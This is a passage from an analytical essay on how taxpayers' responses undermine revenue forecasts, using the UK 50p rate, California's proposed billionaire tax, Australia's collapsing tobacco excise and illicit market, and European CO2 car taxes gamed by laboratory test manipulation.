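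The government again gave a year's notice, and high earners again shifted income in response. The OBR expected them to move about £6.25 billion from 2012/13 into 2013/14. In 2014, using data for 2011/12, the OBR found that high earners had paid less tax than HMRC had projected. But investment income had been weak and the financial sector was struggling, so the OBR saw no strong reason to change its view of the 50 per cent rate.

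The elasticity depends on the tax rules as well as on high earners themselves, although the Treasury and the OBR both treated it as a fact about high earners. In 2011 the government cut the limit on pension contributions with tax relief from £255,000 a year to £50,000, which removed one of the easier ways to reduce taxable income. Measures like this lower the elasticity and raise the revenue-maximising rate. The estimate of 0.46 came from decades when the British tax system had different loopholes and governments usually changed the top rate with immediate effect. The Lucas critique applies in a mild form, because an elasticity from those years could not show what people would do with a year's warning.

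### California's $100 billion

In October 2025 a Californian health workers' union proposed a one-off tax of 5 per cent on the net worth of the state's billionaires. Most of the money would replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. The tax would apply to billionaires resident in California on 1 January 2026 and cover their worldwide wealth at the end of that year, except property and pensions. Voters would decide on the proposal, which became Proposition 40, in November 2026.

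Supporters said California's billionaire tax would raise $100 billion. At the launch, The San Francisco Standard's *If you're reading this and you're a California billionaire, hide your wallet* calculated that figure as 5 per cent of the billionaires' combined wealth of $2 trillion. This is a static costing. Hoover Institution's *The Billionaire Wealth Tax* (2026), a popular summary by opponents at a Stanford research institute, also treated the sponsors' estimate as static.

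But the sponsors' estimate, from Galle, Gamage and colleagues (2026) in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax*, had already deducted a tenth for all avoidance, evasion and departure. Saez, who had worked on the British elasticity of 0.46, co-wrote the report. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, repeated the calculation with share prices of July 2026. By then the billionaires had $2,307 billion, and a 5 per cent tax on that, less a tenth, comes to $104 billion. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*, an essay by critics of the tax, also acknowledged the deduction. As in Britain, the two sides disagreed about the size of the response.

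The deduction of a tenth was an assumption, and it may have been too small. An estimate published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office for a federal wealth tax used a deduction of 15 per cent, although Americans cannot escape a federal tax by moving to another state. Boll and colleagues also cited research on state estate taxes, which take about 8 per cent of a billionaire's wealth at death and reduce the number of billionaires who die in the state by 35 per cent. Scaling that effect down in proportion suggests that a 5 per cent tax announced well in advance would shrink the tax base by 21 per cent.

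Boll and colleagues thought this figure was too high for Proposition 40, because billionaires had so little time to leave. The drafters had chosen the residency date to prevent forestalling, much as the British Treasury had warned banks in 1978 that new deposit limits might start from a date before the announcement. But California's date came after the announcement, so billionaires had about eleven weeks to leave from when the union first filed its proposal, and five from the release of the final text on 26 November.

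### Who had left by New Year's Day

Economists at the Hoover Institution, led by Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros, looked for billionaires who had publicly left the state before the deadline. They found six, including the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin and the investor Peter Thiel. They first estimated that the tax would raise about $40 billion. By the time of the vote, CBS News was reporting that they put the wealth gone at $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the total, and the revenue at about $30 billion.

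The departures account for less than half of the gap between this estimate and the sponsors'. Liberty Lens first removed people it believed had not been residents, and calculated that a 5 per cent tax on the rest would come to $94.2 billion before any avoidance. Taking away 30 per cent of that leaves about $66 billion. The rest of the reduction comes from other adjustments, including a discount for the risk of losing in court.

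Gabriel Zucman, who wrote *California Billionaires* with Boll and Saez, replied that several of the leavers had probably not left for tax purposes. California bases residence on where a person's life and work are, so buying a house in Florida or moving a company's registration is not enough. Boll and colleagues checked the names in the press. Brin was reportedly dividing his time between Nevada and California and still working at Google's parent company in Silicon Valley, which would very likely make him a resident. Mark Zuckerberg, another name on some lists, had bought property in Florida but was still running Meta from California. Page had spent little time in the state since late December and might have ended his residence. If Page, Thiel and two others had done so, the tax would have raised $89 billion.

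Page and Brin together owned almost a quarter of California's billionaire wealth. By the sponsors' method, they would have owed roughly $26 billion together, so the forecast depended heavily on how tax officials, and perhaps judges, would classify the two men. British officials had been trying to predict the average behaviour of 300,000 people. An elasticity is a reasonable tool for that, even when nobody can measure it well, but it is much less useful when a few people hold so much of the tax base.

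### One tax or many?

The Hoover economists also argued that the tax would leave California worse off overall, because the state would lose the income tax that departing billionaires would have paid. This claim depends on how long the loss lasts. If California loses $1 billion a year for ever, the total is worth about $67 billion today at their discount rate of 1.5 per cent. If it loses $1 billion a year for five years, the total is at most $5 billion.

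Boll and colleagues called the permanent version the main flaw in the Hoover analysis. They argued that a billionaire who leaves after the residency date still owes the one-off tax, so the only tax reason to leave is fear of another wealth tax. In their view, if none follows, people will return or new billionaires will take their place. This repeats Lucas's argument about temporary and permanent tax credits. It is sound if people believe the tax will happen only once, but they had reasons to doubt that. Boll and colleagues accepted that a successful vote would make further wealth taxes more likely, and after the defeat supporters were already talking about another attempt in 2028.

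The two sides also disagreed about how much income tax California would lose. CalTax, a taxpayers' association that opposed the measure, gave its estimate in the title of *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion in Ongoing Annual Revenue*. Boll and colleagues expected a loss of between $0.15 billion and $0.56 billion. They examined company filings and found that the richest Californians declare very little income because they seldom sell shares. Page and Brin paid no state income tax on their Google wealth in three of the seven years from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster who assumes that income tax rises in proportion to wealth will therefore greatly overestimate how much California loses when the richest residents leave. This part of the sponsors' case seems strong because it rests on public records of share sales and dividends.

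For a wealth tax that recurs every year, Boll and colleagues used a simpler version of the formula for income tax. If each percentage point of tax drives away s per cent of the tax base, revenue peaks at a rate of 1/s. Studies of millionaires in Spain and Switzerland put s at about 10, which implies a peak of 10 per cent a year. Boll and colleagues reduced this to 3.8 per cent because the tax would also shrink fortunes over time. Even the lower figure needs caution, because it assumes that billionaires facing a large tax in California would behave like millionaires facing much smaller differences between Spanish regions or Swiss cantons. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a risk of extremal failure.

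### A tax that nobody paid

Proposition 40 failed in November 2026, with 52 per cent of voters against it. Opponents had outspent supporters by ten to one, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and most kinds of retroactive tax. This will make it harder for future drafters in California to use the most direct defence against forestalling, a residency date that has already passed.

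Nobody paid the tax, so neither forecast can be compared with actual revenue, and no audit or court will determine whether Brin was a resident for its purposes. The vote result is no evidence for the $30 billion estimate, because voters had many reasons to oppose the measure and had heard far more from one side. The episode does show that some very rich people will at least start to move because of a proposal that has not yet qualified for the ballot. Two of the leavers, Don Hankey and Travis Kalanick, reportedly gave the tax as their reason. If the Hoover economists are right about who got out, the leavers also needed little time to do so.

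Supporters took reassurance from the rise in California's share of investment in American start-ups, from an average of 48 per cent between 2006 and 2024 to 82 per cent in the first half of 2026. But Boll and colleagues attributed the surge to a few large investments in artificial intelligence companies, above all Anthropic and OpenAI. These investments could easily hide a fall elsewhere.

A tax that rich Californians did pay is a better guide to how they respond. In 2012 voters approved higher income tax rates for top earners, and Rauh and Shyu (2024) studied the results using state tax records. American Experiment's *Research shows that when California hiked taxes on the rich they left*, a summary by a campaign group that favours lower taxes, reports that departures and other responses removed 45 per cent of the revenue the state had expected from high earners, and 61 per cent within two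 years. It also reports that wealthy Californians became about 40 per cent more likely to leave, though this ratio does not show how many did. These losses are large, similar in scale to those the British Treasury assumed in 2010, but the state still raised more money than before. The tax also fell on income, which is easier to reduce or postpone than a fortune in listed shares.

### How official forecasters treat the response

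Official forecasters in both countries now expect high earners to respond, but they report the response differently. In 2012 the OBR gave a single central estimate, warned that the uncertainty was huge, and published the elasticity it had used. Others could then redo the calculation with a different elasticity, as Browne and Phillips later did.

In a December 2025 letter on the billionaire tax, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), a non-partisan adviser to the state legislature, said that the state would probably collect "tens of billions of dollars" but that the exact amount was very hard to predict. That range includes both the Hoover economists' $30 billion and the $89 billion that Boll and colleagues expected if four billionaires had left. Such a vague estimate may have been the most honest one available when so much depended on the legal status of a few people, but it did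 not help voters choose between the two estimates.

The office became less certain that the tax would reduce income tax revenue. In the December letter, it called a continuing loss of "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" a year likely. In the ballot analysis, *Proposition 40* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office called the loss only possible and put it at less than $1 billion a year. The earlier estimate had only a lower limit, and the new upper limit ruled out the figure that CalTax had published.

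The Legislative Analyst's Office also lists such losses separately from the new revenue, which matters when the two affect different budgets. It expected another proposal, a tax on incomes above $10 million to pay for elections, to raise several billion dollars a year, but it also expected high earners' reactions to cost the state's general budget a few billion. Proposition 40 would have worked in a similar way. Nine tenths of its revenue would have gone to health care, while any lost income tax would have come out of the fund that also pays for schools and prisons. An elections office or a hospital that looked only at its own income would have judged the tax that funded it a success, whatever the general budget lost.

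Forecasters for the American federal government leave out part of the response to a tax change by convention. In an estimate from May 2025, the Tax Policy Center (2025), a research group in Washington, explained that the rules used by Congress and the executive branch require forecasters to assume that a tax change leaves gross domestic product, and therefore total wealth, unchanged. An estimate can still allow for taxpayers who hide income or move it to another year. The OBR made a comparable choice in 2012, when it left its economic forecast unchanged because it judged that the Budget's measures would probably have little net effect on spending.

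## Australia's tobacco tax and the illegal market

Australia has some of the most expensive legal cigarettes in the world because successive governments raised the tax on them to make people smoke less. In the early 2020s, smokers bought so many cigarettes from illegal sellers that the government lost most of its tobacco revenue. Officials were also left unsure how much Australians were smoking, because untaxed cigarette purchases leave no record like the tax returns where they can at least look for missing income when high earners avoid a tax.

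The tobacco tax, called excise, is a fixed sum on each cigarette. It rose by at least 12 per cent a year from 2013 to 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's nicotine use soars 40% on black market cigarettes*. Two academics wrote in the University of Sydney's *Tobacco excise revenue has tanked amid a booming black market* (2025) that the tax also rises every March and September in line with wages, and that the government added an extra 5 per cent a year for three years from September 2023. By 2026 the tax was about A$1.50 a cigarette, or A$30 on a packet of 20.

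Tobacco tax revenue peaked at A$16.3 billion in 2019/20 and then fell, although the rate kept rising. The government collected A$12.6 billion in 2022/23. In May 2026 it expected A$4.1 billion for 2025/26 and just over A$2 billion a year by 2030. MacroBusiness' *Excise revenue collapse backs federal budget into a corner* (2026) reports that the rate had risen 28 per cent since 2023. If the government was collecting a third of its 2022/23 revenue at a rate 28 per cent higher, legal sales must have fallen by about three quarters in three years.

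### Four forecasts for one year

The Treasury did not foresee how fast this would happen. The table shows what it expected to collect in the year from July 2025 to June 2026.

| Date of forecast | Tobacco revenue for 2025/26 | Change from previous forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | A$8.65 billion | |
| March 2025 | A$7.05 billion | −18.5% |
| December 2025 | about A$5.45 billion | −22.7% |
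| May 2026 | A$4.1 billion | about −24% |

The first two figures come from the Australian Government's *Statement 4*, the revenue chapter of the March 2025 budget. Johnson's *Jim Chalmers won't back down on tobacco excise stance* reported the December 2025 cut, and Shteyman's *Up in smoke* reported the one in May 2026. The financial year had less than two months left by then, so the last estimate was probably close to the final result. Seventeen months earlier, the Treasury had expected more than twice as much. It cut its estimate by a larger proportion each time, which suggests that it kept expecting the decline to slow.

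The March 2025 budget attributed its downgrade of tobacco revenue to weak collections and "a weaker outlook for excisable tobacco volumes", meaning fewer taxed cigarettes. It mentioned new money to fight the illegal trade, but its explanation of the downgrade gave no figure for the size of that trade. The December 2025 update cut forecast revenue over four years by a further A$8.2 billion, citing a "persistent and significant decline in legal tobacco consumption" (quoted in Shteyman, *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco*).

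A fall in legal tobacco sales could mean that the tax is succeeding or failing. Sales fall by the same amount whether a smoker quits, which is the aim of the tax, or switches to an illegal brand and smokes as much as before, or more. Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, said he wanted revenue to fall because "more people are giving up the darts, not because of organised crime". Forecasters also need to know whether smokers are quitting or switching, because people tend to quit gradually, whereas switching can spread as fast as illegal shops open.

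The missing sales also distorted the national accounts, as the economist John Quiggin described in Switzer's *How illegal tobacco is messing up Australian economic data* (2026). When smokers moved their spending to illegal shops, much of it dropped out of the figures. The Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated that it had understated a year's growth in household consumption by more than half a percentage point.

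### Fewer smokers, more nicotine

Two official measures of smokers' behaviour differed sharply. In the second half of 2025 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare surveyed more than 17,500 people aged 14 and over and found that 5.6 per cent smoked daily, down from 8.3 per cent in 2022/23. This was the lowest rate on record, Xinhua's *Australian smoking rate fell to new low in 2025* (2026) reported. In 2025, 7.8 per cent smoked at least once a month. The share who had used any nicotine product in the past year also fell, from 17.4 to 15.2 per cent.

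In June 2026 the statistics bureau published experimental estimates of nicotine consumption based on sewage. Shteyman, in *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*, reported that Australians consumed 40 per cent more nicotine in 2025 than in 2017. The population grew by 14 per cent, so consumption per person rose by about 23 per cent. The bureau also estimated that the illegal share rose from 12 to 80 per cent. These figures imply that legal consumption fell by about two thirds while illegal consumption grew ninefold.

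The body breaks nicotine down into other chemicals, including cotinine and hydroxycotinine, and excretes them. Chemists measure how much of these chemicals reaches a treatment plant and use that to calculate how much nicotine the local population consumed. The bureau compared this total with legal sales, which it estimated from supermarket scanner data and tax records, and used the difference to estimate the illegal share. An error in either figure therefore affects the illegal estimate. If the sales records miss some nicotine gum, the method will count it as illegal. The bureau also cannot tell from sewage which products people used, or whether more people were using nicotine or the same people were using more.

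Some reports, including Macquarie University's *Four out of five cigarettes smoked in Australia are illegal*, took an estimate that 80 per cent of nicotine is illegal and applied it to cigarettes alone. The illegal share of tobacco is probably somewhat lower, because the total includes vapes, nearly all of which are sold illegally in Australia. The Parliamentary Budget Office (2026), which costs policies for Australia's parliament, assumes that tobacco makes up three quarters of nicotine use and vapes a quarter, and that 75 per cent of the tobacco is illegal. On those figures illegal tobacco is 56 per cent of all nicotine use, and adding the vapes brings the illegal total to about 80 per cent.

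Earlier official estimates of the illegal share of tobacco were much lower. *The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a report by the main opposition's Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, cites a tax office estimate of 25 per cent for 2023/24. The government's Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner put the share at 50 to 60 per cent for the following year, and the bureau's method gives 69 per cent on a comparable basis. Much of this apparent growth may come from better measurement, since the tax office had warned that its figure might be too low.

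### Simon Chapman's objections

The public health researcher Simon Chapman, a veteran critic of the tobacco industry, disputed that the sewage figures were evidence of more smoking. In *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again*, Chapman (2026) argued that existing smokers and vapers could be taking in more nicotine. Many vapes now contain nicotine salts, which make a strong dose easier to inhale, and some disposable vapes are advertised as providing 180,000 puffs. In the United States, the nicotine sold each month in e-cigarettes rose by 249 per cent between February 2020 and June 2024. More Australians were also using nicotine pouches, patches and gum.

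A separate sewage study, *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), partly supports him. It tested for anabasine, a chemical found in tobacco but not in patches or gum. Nicotine from tobacco fell by 5 per cent a year in major cities between 2017 and 2023, while total nicotine there stayed stable. Over the same period, illegal tobacco use nationally rose from about 1,350 to 3,400 tonnes. So people were smoking less, but more of what they smoked was illegal. Chapman has warned that vape liquid can contain anabasine too, though if it does, tobacco use probably fell faster than the study estimated. However, the samples stop in April 2023, and legal sales fell steeply after that.

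The survey also has problems. James Martin, Edward Jegasothy and Paul Kelaita, who want a lower tax, pointed out in the University of Sydney's *Three things Australia must do to end the tobacco wars* (2026) that people tend to under-report how much they consume, especially of illegal products. The steepest fall in smoking on record came as smokers were switching to illegal tobacco, so under-reporting may explain some of it. Chapman had already called this kind of argument puerile, because nobody has been prosecuted for having less than commercial quantities of illegal cigarettes, and the same survey has asked about illegal drugs for years.

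The survey's results suggest that smokers underreported their use of illegal tobacco. Only 34 per cent of them said they had recently used it. If 75 per cent of all tobacco was illegal, these smokers would have had to smoke nearly six times as much per person as the rest, even if they never bought a legal packet. If it was 55 per cent, the middle of the commissioner's range, they would have had to smoke more than twice as much. Many smokers probably hid their illegal purchases or did not realise that the tobacco was illegal. This is a reason to be cautious about the record low, though it doesn't mean they denied smoking altogether. The most likely explanation is that fewer Australians smoke than in 2017 and that those who still use nicotine use more of it.

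### How far the tax would have to fall

In August 2026 two opposition parties proposed cutting tobacco excise to make legal cigarettes competitive again, One Nation by 75 per cent and the Coalition by 80 per cent. The following month, the Parliamentary Budget Office updated its method for costing such plans.

The method relies on cross-price elasticities, which measure the percentage change in demand for one product when the price of another rises by 1 per cent. The office uses a value of 1 between legal and illegal versions of the same product, so if legal cigarettes became 10 per cent cheaper, demand for illegal ones would fall by about 10 per cent. It uses only 0.149 between cigarettes and vapes. But it applies these numbers only to products a smoker would consider buying, and it assumes smokers generally won't switch to anything that costs over 50 per cent more than what they use now.

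In the office's figures for 2026/27, a legal cigarette costs 53 cents before tax and carries A$1.76 in excise and sales tax, which makes A$2.29. An illegal one costs 69 cents. Someone who smokes illegal cigarettes will therefore consider legal ones only when the price falls to

1.5 × 0.69 = A$1.035,

or about A$1.04. If sellers pass the whole saving on to customers, this requires a tax cut of

(2.29 − 1.035) ÷ 1.76 = 71 per cent.

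Sales tax adds 10 per cent to the price, including the excise, so it falls when excise does. Excise itself would have to fall by about 74 per cent to bring the legal price down to the illegal one. One Nation's cut would just be enough, but under the Coalition's, a legal packet would still cost about A$18.50, compared with A$13.80 for an illegal one.

A smaller cut would do little in this model. Halving the tax would lower the price of a legal cigarette to A$1.41, which is still twice the illegal price. The government would lose half its revenue on each packet and win back very few smokers. The price might fall less than that, because the office expects suppliers to keep part of a small cut as profit.

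The office assumes that illegal sellers would not change their prices, but admits that this is highly uncertain. Each cent they cut from the price of a cigarette would lower the price that legal cigarettes had to reach by one and a half cents. If they charged 60 cents a cigarette, the tax would have to fall by 79 per cent instead of 71. Chapman reported in December 2025 that some smokers were buying cartons at A$7 a packet, or 35 cents a cigarette. At that price, legal cigarettes would have to cost less than 53 cents each, which is impossible even with no tax.

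The Lucas critique applies here, because illegal sellers settled on 69 cents when legal sellers were charging A$2.29. They might well charge less if the legal price were A$1. A price war would still reduce criminals' profits, which is one of the Coalition's aims, but it would also make smoking cheaper.

### What the Coalition's sums leave out

According to the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter's *Australia's Coalition Looking to Stop Illicit Tobacco, Gangs* (2026), the Coalition said Parliamentary Budget Office modelling showed its package could improve the budget by about A$8 billion over four years. Cigarettes alone are unlikely to produce this gain. An 80 per cent cut in excise leaves a fifth of the tax on each cigarette, so legal sales would have to grow fivefold to raise the same revenue. Legal sellers have a quarter of the tobacco market, so winning all of it would only quadruple their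 sales.

The rest would have to come from elsewhere. The package would also legalise and tax vapes and nicotine pouches, and people might smoke more. The Coalition's revenue would also be measured against a low baseline, because the government already expects its tobacco revenue to halve again by 2030.

More smoking would help the budget but defeat the original purpose of the tax. The office's model assumes that 17 per cent of Australians will go on using nicotine, and that when the price of cigarettes falls by 1 per cent, each smoker buys 0.9 per cent more. The office says it does not count health effects, so a politician who judged the whole policy by the model's result would be using the wrong objective function.

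The elasticities are also doubtful for a change this large. The office took most of them from a 2018 analysis of American products and adjusted them for Australia. An 80 per cent tax cut in a mostly illegal market is probably far outside the conditions those estimates came from, so extremal failure is a real risk.

### The case for a lower tax

Lachlan Vass, an economist at the research institute e61, argued that excise gave criminals an incentive of A$30 a packet, and that enforcement would not end the trade while that incentive remained. He wanted to cut excise to its 2019 level or lower and strengthen enforcement. He thought a tax cut alone would probably fail because illegal distribution networks were now well established. If he is right, Australia cannot recover its old revenue just by returning to its old tax rate.

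Chapman calculated that a legal packet would cost about A$22 at 2019 tax levels, just above the A$20.70 at which smokers of illegal cigarettes start to switch in the Budget Office's model. Martin, Jegasothy and Kelaita reject the idea of a threshold and argue that a tax cut doesn't need to close the price gap, because every dollar off the gap makes illegal cigarettes less attractive to buy and less profitable to sell. The main dispute is whether smokers respond gradually. If they do, a moderate cut is worth trying, but if they ignore legal cigarettes until the prices are close, the cut would mostly lose tax revenue.

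The three researchers' main precedent is Canada, which cut its tobacco excise sharply in 1994 in response to smuggling. Seizures of contraband tobacco fell by 94 per cent within six years. They say a government-commissioned evaluation and academic studies attributed most of the fall to the tax cut. But Canada increased enforcement at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The researchers do not say what happened to smoking.

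Seizures are also a poor measure of success, because they can rise when customs officers catch a larger share of the illegal trade or when there is more of it to catch. Supporters of Canada's tax cut cite falling seizures as evidence that it worked, while Australian ministers cite record seizures as evidence that enforcement is working.

Some advocates of a lower tax have a commercial interest in it. The supermarket chain Ritchies released a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics and, in *Oxford Economics report shows tobacco excise provides solution to Chalmers' Budget hole*, presented it as showing A$67 billion in lost excise over a decade. According to Chapman, the economist Sinclair Davidson, another critic of the tax, took part four times in an invitation-only forum run by the tobacco industry. Martin, Jegasothy and Kelaita, however, declared that they had never taken tobacco industry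 money. Martin and Jegasothy have research funding from the Department of Home Affairs, part of the government whose policy they criticise.

### The case for enforcement

Cancer Council Australia's *New ABS estimates on illicit nicotine show need for urgent enforcement crackdown* argued that a tax cut would make legal tobacco cheaper and raise the industry's profits while the illegal market continued. The charity wanted a national licensing scheme for sellers, tougher penalties and more advertising to help people quit. Generation Vape's *Illicit tobacco use by Australian young adults in 2026* (2026) also blamed weak laws governing the sale and supply of tobacco. For example, Queensland could once close an illegal tobacconist for only 72 hours. It can now close one for three months, and a landlord who knowingly lets a shop to one risks a fine of up to A$161,300 or a year in jail.

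In November 2026 the commissioner reported that the illegal market had shrunk for the first time in years. HeadTopics' *Australia's Illicit Tobacco Market Shrinks After Years of Growth, Government Data Shows*, which its newsroom compiled from press reports with the help of AI, put the fall at 79 tonnes, from 5,972 to 5,893. That is only 1.3 per cent, but the market had been growing by 22.6 per cent a year and would have reached about 7,300 tonnes after another year at that rate. The true total could have been as low as 4,453 tonnes, a fall of a quarter.

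A fall of 1.3 per cent is small for an estimate this uncertain, and the commissioner had changed the data used to calculate it. The new estimate combined sewage tests with the household survey, so it may be too low if smokers who buy illegally under-reported their smoking. Border officers seized 730 tonnes of tobacco in three months. At that rate, they would seize half as much in a year as Australians are estimated to buy illegally, so either they have become very effective or the market is larger than estimated.

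### Tax, enforcement or vapes?

The tax makes illegal cigarettes more profitable. The statistics bureau found that their price had stayed roughly constant while excise rose, so smokers saved more and more by switching. But tax alone does not explain the timing. Excise rose fastest before 2020, yet revenue was still growing at the end of that period and collapsed only later, when the yearly increases were smaller. A large price gap may have existed for some time before criminals built the supply chains and shops to exploit it.

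Other countries' experience is hard to interpret. In *From smuggling to spin*, the British anti-smoking group ASH cites a 2019 World Bank report that found larger illegal markets in countries with low tobacco taxes. That is evidence against a simple link between tax and smuggling, but countries with low taxes may also have weaker customs services. If so, the comparison is weak evidence of what a tax cut would do in Australia. Britain has high taxes, and ASH reports in *New official estimate of the illicit tobacco market* that the illegal share of its cigarettes fell from 16.9 per cent in 2005/06 to 10.5 per cent in 2023/24. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, rejects the official figures in *Legal tobacco sales halve in four years as black market booms* because legal sales have fallen so fast.

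Australia's restrictions on vaping probably explain less of the lost revenue. The government limited legal vapes to pharmacies in 2024, but tobacco revenue had already fallen by almost a quarter by 2022/23. Smokers who switched to vapes would also have stopped paying tobacco excise whether or not the vapes were legal. The restrictions do help explain why so much nicotine counts as illegal, since illegal vapes make up about 25 of the 80 percentage points. The restrictions may also have helped illegal tobacconists by giving them a second product to sell.

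Estimates of the lost tax can exaggerate how much the government could recover. According to Tobacco Reporter, the Australian Institute of Criminology put lost excise at A$9.7 billion for 2024/25. That figure is close to what the government would have collected if every illegal cigarette had carried full excise, so it is in effect a static costing. But smokers would buy fewer cigarettes at A$2.29 each than they do at 69 cents. If the Budget Office's elasticity of 0.9 held over such a large price change, they would buy about a third as many.

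Meciar, Puljević and Gartner (2026), in *Cutting the tobacco excise won't stop the illegal trade*, accept that high tax makes untaxed sales profitable but argue that this incentive does not cause the illegal trade by itself. That seems right. High tax and weak enforcement each made the other more damaging, so there may be no meaningful way to assign each a percentage of the blame. Like the tax on top incomes, the excise has a revenue-maximising rate, and that rate depends on how well the government polices the shops.

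Excise is the same across Australia, so differences between the states offer a way to test enforcement separately. South Australia, Queensland and New South Wales were closing illegal shops by late 2025, while Victoria began only in September 2026. The assistant customs minister, Julian Hill, said there was very early evidence that nicotine users in Queensland were returning to legal sellers. If taxed sales recover there and not in Victoria, the case for enforcement will be much stronger, provided that the missing Queensland customers have not started ordering online instead.

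## Car taxes based on laboratory emissions tests

European officials who taxed cars on their carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions relied on a laboratory figure for each model. The figure left out the other harmful gases in the exhaust, and by the mid-2010s it was far below the CO2 that the same cars emitted on the road.

Britain began to base its annual vehicle duty on this figure in 2001 and its company-car tax in 2002. Employees who use a company car privately pay income tax on a percentage of its list price. In 2002/03 this was 15% for a petrol car rated at 165 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km) or less, and it rose by one percentage point for every extra 5 g/km, up to 35%.

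Other countries followed with new taxes, France and Spain in 2008, Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010 (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*). The European Union also set a limit on the average rating of the cars each manufacturer sold. It announced the limit in 2007, made it law in 2009 and began to enforce it in 2012. If manufacturers had kept selling the same cars, they would have paid an average fine of €1,250 a car.

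### The shift to diesel

A tax on CO2 alone favoured diesel cars. A diesel engine burns less fuel than a similar petrol engine, so it usually emits less CO2, although each litre of diesel contains more carbon. But diesel cars emitted more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form fine particles and ozone.

British officials knew about this problem and added three percentage points to the company-car tax rate for most diesels, but that offset a CO2 advantage of only 15 g/km. If a £20,000 car came in a petrol version rated at 190 g/km and a diesel version rated at 160 g/km, the driver was taxed on 20 per cent of the price for the petrol car and 18 per cent for the diesel, including the surcharge. A driver who paid income tax at 40 per cent therefore owed £1,600 a year for the petrol car and £1,440 for the diesel.

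Diesels rose from about one in seven new British cars in 2000 to about half by the early 2010s. The tax was not the only cause, because diesel engines had also become quieter and more powerful. About half of new French cars were already diesels in 2000, eight years before France's CO2 tax, largely because France taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Britain taxed the two fuels equally, so the car taxes probably had more effect on diesel sales there.

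The omission would have done less harm if the separate legal limits on nitrogen oxides had worked. But laboratories checked those limits in the same test as CO2, and many diesels that passed emitted several times the limit on the road. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed illegal software that detected the test. Published estimates attribute thousands of early deaths a year in Europe to nitrogen oxides from diesel vehicles. Those totals include diesels that people would have bought without a CO2 tax, so the tax caused only part of the harm.

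### How to improve a test result legally

The CO2 figure came from a procedure called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver drove a car through a fixed series of speeds on a treadmill while equipment captured the exhaust. In a separate test, engineers let a car coast to measure its air resistance. Manufacturers paid the outside laboratories that ran the tests.

The rules did not expressly forbid manufacturers from modifying the test car. Reynaert and Sallee describe how manufacturers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over body seams, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. These were reporting responses, because customers' cars still had their mirrors and used as much fuel as before. Manufacturers could also tune an engine to be especially efficient at the exact speeds used in the test.

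Some changes are partly a real response and partly a way of improving the test score. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car is standing still, saves some fuel in traffic, but it saves more in a test that includes a lot of standing still.

### Evidence from Dutch fuel cards

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap between cars' fuel consumption in the test and on the road with records from TravelCard, a Dutch fuel-card company. Drivers, most of them in company cars, swiped a card at the pump and typed in the odometer reading. Dividing the litres they bought by the kilometres driven since their last visit gives the car's fuel consumption on the road. After removing unreliable readings, Reynaert and Sallee had records of 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

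Cars from the late 1990s used about 12 per cent more fuel than their official rating, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 per cent more. The average rating had fallen from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 by 2014, but actual consumption was still 5.9 litres. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that around 65 per cent of the apparent improvement since the policies began was false. They extended the result to the whole of Europe and valued the missing CO2 savings at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, or about 30 million tonnes a year at their price of $40 a tonne.

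Fast driving and air conditioning can cause a gap between test and road results without any gaming, but they could explain the rise only if drivers had changed their habits a great deal in a few years. The rise remained when Reynaert and Sallee controlled for the model of car, the distance each person drove and the month of each purchase. It shrank from 41 percentage points to 34 when they also controlled for the car's age. The gap grew at all ten of the largest brands in their data, and differences between vehicles did not increase. This is consistent with a limit on fleet averages, which gives a manufacturer a reason to improve every car's score.

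Their evidence on the cause is weaker because the European limit applied to every large manufacturer, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. They also wrote that no European policy depended directly on the ratings before 2007, but Britain's taxes already did. In their data, the gap changed little in the first years of those taxes. This suggests that one country's tax gave manufacturers less reason to game a Europe-wide test than the threat of fines on all their European sales did.

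Company-car drivers may also be untypical, because many do not pay for their own fuel. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the gap in a series of reports ending with *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019). The 2017 edition put the gap at around 42 per cent, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). A later ICCT report, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), used fuel logs that mostly private German drivers had posted on a website. On that measure, the gap rose from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016. The sources' estimates of the gap differ, but all show a large increase.

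### Why car buyers may have gained

Gaming does not necessarily leave buyers worse off, even though they pay for fuel that the label said they would not need. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before* put the extra cost at about €450 a year when the gap for private cars was 31 per cent. That sum compares a driver's fuel bill with the bill implied by the label, rather than with what the driver would have paid if manufacturers had been honest.

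Suppose a buyer pays £1,500 extra for a car because its label shows lifetime fuel savings of £2,000, but the car saves only £1,200. The label overstated the savings by £800, but she loses only £300 by choosing the car. Reynaert and Sallee call this kind of loss choice distortion.

They also consider how gaming affects prices. If there is no emissions policy, a flattering label makes a car more attractive, so the manufacturer can charge more, which adds to the buyer's loss. Under a strict emissions limit, however, gaming saves the manufacturer the cost of complying honestly, and competition passes some of that saving on to buyers. If honest compliance would have added £500 to the price of every car, the buyer with the misleading label is £200 better off than she would have been with an honest one.

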